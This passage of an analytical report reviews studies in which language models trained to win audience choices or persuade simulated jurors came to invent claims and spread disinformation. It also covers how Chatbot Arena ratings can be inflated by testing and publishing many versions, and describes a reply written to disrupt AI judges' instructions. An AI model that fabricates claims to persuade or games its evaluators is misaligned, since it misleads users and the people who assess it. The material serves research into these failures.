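| Sales | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 56.3% | 2.28% → 2.41% | – |
| Sales | Llama, text feedback | 55.9% | 2.28% → 2.60% | – |
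| Elections | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 52.4% | 5.70% → 6.97% | 26.69% → 30.01% |
| Elections | Qwen, text feedback | 53.0% | 5.70% → 7.23% | 26.69% → 29.87% |
| Elections | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 54.2% | 5.08% → 6.41% | 23.02% → 24.45% |
| Elections | Llama, text feedback | 54.9% | 5.08% → 6.41% | 23.02% → 24.97% |
| Social media | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 55.4% | 1.66% → 3.97% | 1.60% → 1.69% |
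| Social media | Qwen, text feedback | 57.5% | 1.66% → 4.79% | 1.60% → 1.86% |
| Social media | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 52.8% | 7.78% → 6.64% | 0.98% → 1.24% |
| Social media | Llama, text feedback | 52.4% | 7.78% → 5.53% | 0.98% → 1.37% |

The largest relative increase was in the share of Qwen's social-media posts containing disinformation. With text feedback, it rose 188.6%, from 1.66% to 4.79%, or from about 17 posts in 1,024 to 49. Llama's share fell 28.9%, from 7.78% to 5.53%, although its posts also became more popular. Some of the other relative changes involve very few messages. For example, Llama's 39.8% increase in unsafe encouragement is about four more posts in 1,024.

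The abstract combines some figures from different models or training methods. For sales, the 6.3% gain comes from Llama with rejection fine-tuning, which increased deceptive marketing by only 5.7%. The 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing comes from Llama with text feedback, which won 55.9% of comparisons. For elections, the 4.9% gain in votes comes from Llama with text feedback, which increased disinformation by 26.2% and populism by 8.5%. The abstract instead reports increases of 22.3% and 12.5%, which come from Qwen with rejection fine-tuning. The social-media figures all come from Qwen with text feedback. The gains in sales, votes and engagement are percentage points above an even split with the untrained model.

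El and Zou also tested one of the trained models on people. They showed 38 participants pairs of descriptions of 49 products, one written by the untrained Llama and the other by Llama trained with text feedback. The participants preferred the trained model's description in 520 of 925 choices (56.2%), close to the simulated 55.9%. The significance test treats these choices as independent, although each person made about 24 of them. The experiment supports the simulated gain in persuasiveness for this model and task, but it didn't measure whether people noticed false claims.

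### How reliable are the increases?

The probes measure some kinds of deception better than others. The disinformation probe checks whether a message contains a number or quantitative claim that isn't in its source. It flagged a post that gave the death toll of a bombing as 80 when the article said at least 78, but it would miss an invented quotation. The misrepresentation probe tests whether a message recommends or justifies conduct that would probably count as unfair or deceptive trading. One trained model advertised a watch case as silicone, which the product description didn't mention. The populism probe detects phrases such as "take back", which can be inflammatory without being false.

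Human labels agreed with the unsafe-encouragement probe in 16 of 20 cases and with each of the other probes in 18 of 20. Each sample had only ten messages meant to be harmless, too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of a few per cent. Most of the rates in the table are also only a few per cent.

El and Zou ran each probe three times and averaged the results. In two of the three runs, the untrained Llama and the one trained with text feedback had the same misrepresentation rate, 2.54%. The 14.0% rise reported in the abstract therefore comes entirely from the other run.

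El and Zou also repeated the training with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Win rates rose again. Misrepresentation also rose, by an average of 18.0%, and populism rose by 19.3%. But election disinformation didn't change on average, and unsafe encouragement fell by 5.7%. They conclude that the effect depends on the audience and on the behaviour measured.

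The repeat also gives an idea of how noisy the results are. An untrained model's messages shouldn't depend on which audience will read them, yet the rate of disinformation in untrained Llama's social-media posts was 7.78% in one experiment and 5.86% in the other. Differences of a percentage point or two may therefore be due to chance, and many of the changes in the table are that small. Qwen's rise in social-media disinformation with text feedback is more convincing, since the rate reached 4.79% with both audiences.

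### Was rivalry the cause?

El and Zou's experiment doesn't separate the effect of competition, which they blame, from the effect of persuasion. The same model wrote both messages without a rival message to respond to, and the audience chose the more appealing one. The model couldn't attack or sabotage a competitor, as the firms in the two-firm market could, and its rival didn't improve during training.

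An absolute score might well have favoured the same draft. Suppose the 20 readers had rated each pitch separately, giving the one that invented a silicone case an average of 7 out of 10 and the honest one 6. Training on those ratings would also have reinforced the invention. The study didn't train any models on such ratings, so its results show that selecting for audience choice can increase deception, but not that rivalry is the cause.

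A control experiment could compare four versions of the training, with the same starting model, sources, audience and number of examples.

| Version | Messages the model learns to imitate |
|---|---|
| Random | One of its two drafts, picked at random |
| Approval | Drafts that readers, seeing one at a time, rate above a cutoff fixed in advance for each source |
| Choice | The draft that most readers prefer to another by the same model |
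| Rivalry | Messages that beat those of a second model, which is also training and whose latest message the writer can see |

The random version would show what fine-tuning does without any selection. If the approval and choice versions increased false claims equally, the comparison itself would have no added effect. A further increase in the rivalry version would suggest that a live competitor increases false claims. Researchers would need to compare the versions when they are similarly persuasive, because a version that trained more effectively might produce more false claims for that reason alone. They would also need to train each version several times and check every factual claim, not only the numbers.

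Records of real clicks could be used to reward an ad either for beating another ad or for its own click rate. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained AdLlama, a model that rewrites ads. Meta compared past ads that differed only in their text, treated the one with the higher click rate as the winner, and fitted a Bradley-Terry reward model to the results. A reward model that predicted click rates directly was worse at ranking similar ads. In a ten-week trial with 34,849 advertisers, AdLlama raised click rates by 6.7%, from about 3.1% to 3.3%, compared with a model trained to imitate good ads. The trial mainly measured clicks and the number of ad variations created, so it doesn't show whether the ads became less accurate.

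*Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (2026) also trained an eight-billion-parameter model on clicks in both ways. Both versions were better than any untuned model at predicting which of two headlines would get more clicks. Untuned models' answers differed systematically from people's actual clicks, which is a reason for caution about audiences simulated by GPT-4o-mini.

### Deception without a rival

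One study comes close to the approval version of the control. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B to act as prosecutors in historical cases from the Old Bailey, London's criminal court. Each case came with a fixed list of evidence, which made invented claims easier to identify. The prosecutor had three turns to persuade a simulated juror, and its reward was the increase in the juror's stated probability of conviction, plus a small bonus for correct formatting. There was no defence lawyer or competing message.

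The larger model moved a juror who started at 10% up by an average of 37 percentage points before training and 86 after. The number of claims it invented per case rose from about one to more than six. The same model played the juror and counted the invented claims, so its errors could have affected both results. Even so, the rise in invented claims is large enough to be strong evidence that training a model to persuade can produce deception even when it has no rival.

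When Wei and colleagues asked the models whether their invented claims were true, later versions were worse at recognising that the same claims were false, so not all the inventions were deliberate lies. Honest methods such as logical argument were also associated with larger changes in belief, but the reward didn't distinguish them from invention.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) found a smaller effect in conversations with real people in the UK. At each turn, a second model scored at least 12 possible replies by how much it predicted each would change the person's opinion, and the system sent the highest-scoring one. With Llama models, this increased persuasion by 2.32 percentage points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points. The method selected among replies without changing the models' weights.

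The false claims may have been a by-product, since the selected replies contained more factual claims, and telling a model to use fabricated information made it less accurate without making it more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from an earlier experiment, instead of selecting replies, accuracy rose by 4.89 points, with no clear change in persuasion.

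### Can rivalry make it worse?

A rival might increase deception, although deception doesn't require one. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Fan and colleagues, 2026), language models acted as merchants and wrote product listings after seeing their rivals' listings. Fabrication was negligible when a merchant's product was distinctive and rose sharply when many merchants sold the same thing. Under competitive pressure, 63% to 80% of the features the models added were false, even though they had been instructed to be honest. The models had no special training, so the result shows how models respond to rivals but not what they learn from a relative reward.

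*Evolving Deception* (2026) reports that bidding agents optimised only to win became more deceptive. Honest strategies could also win, but deceptive ones transferred better to new settings.

Competition had a different effect in *RLRF* (Mordo, Dekel and colleagues, 2025), which trained models to revise short documents so that a search engine would rank them first. In one version, the training data came from alternative revisions of a document, without competitors. In the other, it came from five copies of a model that competed for 30 rounds, revising their documents in response to the rankings. Against four rivals built on other models, the trained Mistral model came first 29% of the time after training without competitors and 60% after training on data from the competition.

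In most rounds, the trained models' documents were also more faithful to the original text than those of untrained models, possibly because this search engine rewarded relevance to a query, which doesn't require inventing facts. Both trained versions learned from rankings, so the experiment has no model trained on an absolute score for comparison.

### Rewarding accuracy

The simplest safeguard is to refuse the training. When El and Zou tried to fine-tune GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI, the service rejected the elections task but allowed the sales and social media tasks.

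Developers can also put accuracy into the reward if they know the facts. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) measured how far a listener's beliefs were from the truth after a conversation, for instance about the features of a house for sale. Penalizing this gap during training reduced deception by 77.6% compared with other instruction-tuned models. Wei and colleagues got the best balance between persuasion and honesty by combining a penalty for deceptive methods with guidance on acceptable ones and a few honest examples. Training the models to detect fabrications didn't reliably make them more honest.

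An online marketplace often can't check every claim, so Yang and colleagues based a penalty on customer complaints:

loss of reputation = c(1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ)

D is the complaint rate, r is the seller's reputation from 0 to 1, c sets the strength of the penalty, and τ allows for mistaken complaints. With τ at 7.5%, an honest seller with a 5% complaint rate loses nothing. The penalty increases with reputation because buyers check trusted sellers less carefully, so each false claim leads to fewer complaints. With λ = 3.6 and the same complaint rate, a seller with a perfect reputation loses 4.6 times as much as a seller with a reputation of 0.

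In simulations, honest sellers kept all their sales under this rule, compared with 91% under a strong flat penalty. But the penalty alone hardly changed what the merchants wrote. Fabrication fell only when a merchant whose reputation had dropped also received a note with instructions to reconsider what might have reduced its sales. When the merchants kept that note in memory, the fabrication rate fell to 20% for Llama-3.3-70B and 16% for Gemma-3-27B, the two models that had fabricated most. Training on long-term sales might teach a model to connect fabrication with lost sales without a note, but Yang and colleagues didn't test this.

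## Chatbot Arena: developers optimising for a rating against rivals

People's choices can shape models even if they aren't used in training, because a developer can build several versions and release the one people prefer. Many developers get such choices from Chatbot Arena, a website that began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. The company LMArena, now called Arena, later took it over. *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* (Willison, 2025) says that by April 2025 the site's scores were influencing judgments about billions of dollars of investment.

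### How votes become a rating

Visitors choose between two models' answers without seeing the models' names. Arena counts only votes cast before the names appear, which limits the influence of brand loyalty.

*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Chatbot Arena calculated its scores. The site fitted a Bradley-Terry model to all the votes together and treated a tie as half a win for each side. It also fixed the score of one older model, Mixtral-8x7B, at 1,114 as the scale's reference point.

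The leading models have almost the same score. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026) gives the ranking for the week ending 6 September 2026, in which Claude Fable 5 led with 1507 ± 5 points and Claude Opus 4.6 had 1505 ± 4. A two-point lead implies a win rate of 50.3%. The model in 20th place had 1482 points, so the leader would beat it only about 54% of the time. A small change in score can therefore move a model many places.

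Even a model whose score stays the same drops a place whenever a rival overtakes it.

### Publishing the best of several tests

Developers can test unreleased models on the site under code names. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined data on two million battles and 243 models from 42 developers. They found that a few large companies had tested many versions at once, and that the site didn't require them to publish every score. Meta tested 27 versions in March 2025, just before it released Llama 4. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose own models compete on the site.

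Publishing only the best score inflates it, even if all the versions are equally good. Suppose 27 versions have the same true score, and each measured score has an independent, normally distributed error with standard error s. On average, the highest measured score is too high by

27s ∫ z φ(z) Φ(z)²⁶ dz ≈ 2.0s

where φ and Φ are the density and cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution.

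The size of this error in points depends on the number of votes. After n votes against evenly matched opponents, with no ties, the standard error of a model's win rate is 0.5/√n. One rating point changes the win rate by about 0.144 percentage points in an even match, so the standard error of the rating is about 347/√n points.

| Equally good versions tested | Inflation in standard errors | Inflation after 1,000 votes each | After 3,000 votes each |
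|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 points | 14 points |

In the September 2026 ranking, 13 points would have separated first place from about tenth.

*Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, by the leaderboard's operator LMArena, gives a similar estimate of around 11 points of inflation after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and reports that the inflation disappears as new votes arrive. This estimate is slightly below the figure in the table, possibly because ties make scores less noisy.

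Singh and colleagues give much larger figures from a simulation. In one place they report a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions, and in another about 50 points from testing 20. LMArena objects that the researchers chose the spread of the simulated scores arbitrarily. The two figures are also hard to reconcile, because if the scores are normally distributed, the first requires a standard deviation of about 65 points and the second about 27.

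New votes correct for luck but don't remove real differences between versions. Suppose the true scores of 27 versions have a standard deviation of 10 points, and each version gets 3,000 votes. The highest measured score will be about 24 points above the average version's true score. About 7 of those points are luck and will disappear with new votes. The other 17 will remain because they reflect a real advantage in winning votes. LMArena considers this a benefit, because a good test should help developers find their best model. That is true to the extent that votes reward what users need, but the same process will also select a version that wins through flattery or attractive formatting.

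Singh and colleagues also tested the effect on the live site. They submitted two identical copies of a small Cohere model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. LMArena replied that the identical copies' margins of error overlapped, so the gap was noise. LMArena is correct, but a developer who published only the higher score would still have ranked above those four models.

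The two sides also disagreed about whether the testing policy was secret. Singh and colleagues called it unstated and said it favoured certain companies. LMArena answered that its rules had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many versions as the site had room for. The March 2024 rules were published by LMSYS (2024), which then ran the site. Their passage on unreleased models describes private testing but doesn't mention multiple versions. LMArena's later *Chatbot Arena Policy* adds a sentence that allows them.

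### Llama 4 Maverick and the effect of style

Meta released Llama 4 on 5 April 2025 and announced that an "experimental chat version" of one model, Llama 4 Maverick, had scored 1417 on the leaderboard, putting it in second place. Meta stated in a note in the announcement that it had optimised the tested version for conversation. The version available for download was different.

Within days, LMArena said Meta should have made clearer that it had submitted "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena published more than 2,000 of the model's battles and said style and tone were an important factor in the results. It then tested the downloadable version, which ranked 32nd. A Meta executive, Ahmad Al-Dahle, denied that the company had trained Llama 4 on test sets. These statements show that Meta tuned a version to appeal to people and advertised its score, but not how Meta chose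 that version or whether it was the best of the 27.

LMSYS had already tried to separate style from content in an August 2024 post, *Does style matter?* It added style to the Bradley-Terry model:

log-odds that i beats j = rᵢ − rⱼ + β × (difference in style)

The style measures were each answer's length and its number of headings, lists and bold passages. Longer answers won more often, and length had a much larger effect than any formatting measure. After the adjustment, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell in the ranking, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose.

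This adjustment for length relies on votes already cast, so it can't fully distinguish a preference for long answers from a preference for the extra information in them. It also leaves out features such as flattery and emoji, which a developer could still use to gain votes.

### Training on data from the site

Arena also shares conversations from tests of unreleased models with the models' developers "to help them improve their models", under the rules in its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, dated 30 April 2026. A developer that tests more versions has its models in more battles and so receives more prompts.

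Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, had together received 29.7%. LMArena objected that open models made up 40.9% of the site's statistics, not 8.8%. But 8.8% is close to the study's figure for fully open-source models alone. Adding the open-weight models brings the study's total to about 39%, so the two sides mostly disagree about which models to count as open.

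Recent prompts are useful because people often ask the same things. Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January 2025. To measure the benefit of training on such data, they fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter model three times, each with a different share of Arena data. GPT-4o then judged each model's answers against those of Llama-3.1-8B on Arena-Hard, whose 500 prompts come from Chatbot Arena.

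| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on Arena-Hard | Score on MMLU, a general knowledge test |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 112%, while the general knowledge score fell slightly. This suggests the gain was specific to the kind of prompts and answers found on the site. LMArena points out that no people voted in this experiment, so it doesn't show that a model's rating on the site would rise as much. The model may partly have learned to give answers that GPT-4o rates highly.

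In 2024, Xiaosen Zheng and colleagues showed in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* that a program could get high scores from AI judges by giving the same irrelevant reply to every prompt. The reply was written to disrupt the instructions that told the judge how to compare two answers. It achieved a length-corrected win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0 and 83.0% on Arena-Hard. The text exploited the AI judges of the time and would not have won votes from people.

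There is good evidence that Arena gives developers data to improve their models, that Meta submitted a version tuned to human preferences, and that training on Arena data improves results on similar prompts. It is less clear how much other companies train for the ranking. Singh and colleagues think developers probably make active use of the data, given what is at stake, but they had no access to companies' training records. Their evidence that other companies select among versions is also partly indirect. In November 2024, for example, a Google model took first place, an OpenAI model replaced it six days later, and another Google model regained the lead the next day. They argue that Google could hardly have responded so quickly without testing several versions at once.

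LMArena says developers differ in how they use and value human preferences. A high rating therefore doesn't show that a developer trained its model to get one, since a better model should also win more votes.

### Copies, order and missing opponents

A developer can benefit from luck in the ratings without private testing, by publicly submitting near-copies of a model. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, prove that this can help even if every voter's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model. If ten developers each submit one equally good model, each has a 10% chance of coming first. If one submits five copies instead of one, it has five of the 14 models, and its chance rises to about 36%.

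Hays and colleagues then simulated votes using Arena's published scores from 1 January 2026 as the models' true quality. Some models gained seven or more places when their developer added one copy. The gains were larger in categories with fewer votes, such as coding.

Under their remedy, each developer ranks its own models before the votes come in. A model's final score can't be higher than the score of any model its developer ranked above it. Suppose a developer submits two copies of a model and ranks the first higher. If the first scores 1480 and the second 1490, both end up with 1480. If the scores are reversed, neither changes. Either way, the developer's best result is the first copy's score, so the second copy gives it no extra chance of a higher score.

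The method could reduce accuracy if developers rank their models wrongly or dishonestly. Hays and colleagues therefore propose a version that ignores a developer's ranking of two of its models when there are enough votes to separate them clearly.

More votes would reduce these gains from luck, but copies can also shift ratings when the results are partly cyclic, just as a second copy of scissors raises rock's rating. Xing found that Arena votes are partly cyclic, which suggests that chatbot ratings could shift in the same way. In its current rules, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, Arena promises to reweight votes so that scores don't depend on how often it chooses each model, but scores can still depend on which models are in the pool.

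The order of votes mattered in the site's first version, which updated Elo ratings after every battle. Suppose two models start level and each wins five of their ten battles against each other, with K set to 20. If one model wins the first five and the other wins the last five, the later winner finishes about 23 points ahead, because Elo gives more weight to recent results. The Bradley-Terry fit uses all the votes at once and rates the two equally.

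The timing of comparisons still affects ratings if users' questions change and some models have left the site. English prompts fell from over 80% of the total in April 2023 to nearly 50% in January 2025. Singh and colleagues simulated such a change with four models and two kinds of task. Model B beat model D 90% of the time on the first task but only 20% on the second. When the simulated site dropped D before the second task became common, B kept its early wins and avoided the later losses, so it ranked higher than it would have if D had stayed. The order of the other models changed too.

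They also found that 205 of the 243 models on the real site had almost stopped appearing in battles, while an official list named only 47 retired models. Arena's rules now include a public list of all models retired from battles.

### Removing a few votes

Huang and colleagues looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the top model. They used a formula to estimate each vote's influence, removed the most influential votes and recalculated all the scores. The table gives their results for people's votes on several sites and, for comparison, for professional basketball games.

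| Data | Votes or games removed | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 2 | 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | 17 | 109,892 | 0.015% |
| Vision Arena (questions about images) | 28 | 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena (web design) | 18 | 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena (web search) | 61 | 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench (expert judges, 80 fixed questions) | 92 | 3,355 | 2.74% |

The Chatbot Arena data come from an older public collection in which two versions of GPT-4 held the top two places. Both removed votes were losses by the second-placed version, to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Because these losses were unexpected, they lowered its score more than ordinary losses would have.

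This is a worst case, because Huang and colleagues chose the votes with the largest effect. Removing two random votes would be very unlikely to change the leader. The basketball result also shows that a ranking can be sensitive to a few results without any fault in how people vote. When the leaders are nearly level, a small change can reverse their order.

Deliberate interference would take more votes. Huang and colleagues cite one study in which adding a few hundred false votes to about 1.7 million real ones significantly changed the top of the ranking. In another, replacing 10% of the votes with random choices moved two models by up to five places.

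### The site in late 2026

Arena's annualised revenue reached $100 million in June 2026, according to Constantin (2026) in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*. It earns this by selling AI developers and other companies detailed analyses of how models perform with its users. In October it raised $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). Arena therefore earns money from companies it ranks, which is a conflict of interest but not evidence that it favours its customers. Outsiders can check its published code, but only against the portion of its data that it releases.

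Arena has changed its rules since the dispute with Singh and colleagues. If a developer has tested a model privately, Arena marks the model's score as preliminary until the model has received enough votes after its public release. This deals with inflation caused by luck. A developer that wants a score before the public release must confirm in writing that it will release the same model, and Arena removes the model from the ranking if the released version differs. This second rule addresses the problem that Llama 4 Maverick exposed.

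Singh and colleagues had also asked the site to publish every test score and to limit each developer to a fixed number of private versions, such as three at a time. Arena hasn't adopted either proposal. Its rules still let developers test several versions, with no stated limit except the site's capacity, and receive the scores of unreleased ones privately, so developers can still select for whatever wins votes.

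In October 2026 Arena added a ranking for behaviour that a vote between two answers might miss. According to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), the new ranking measures whether models take actions users didn't request, attribute statements to the wrong source or falsely claim to have finished a task. Several OpenAI models were near the top of the first results. A Claude Fable model came ninth, although one had led the vote-based ranking a month earlier.
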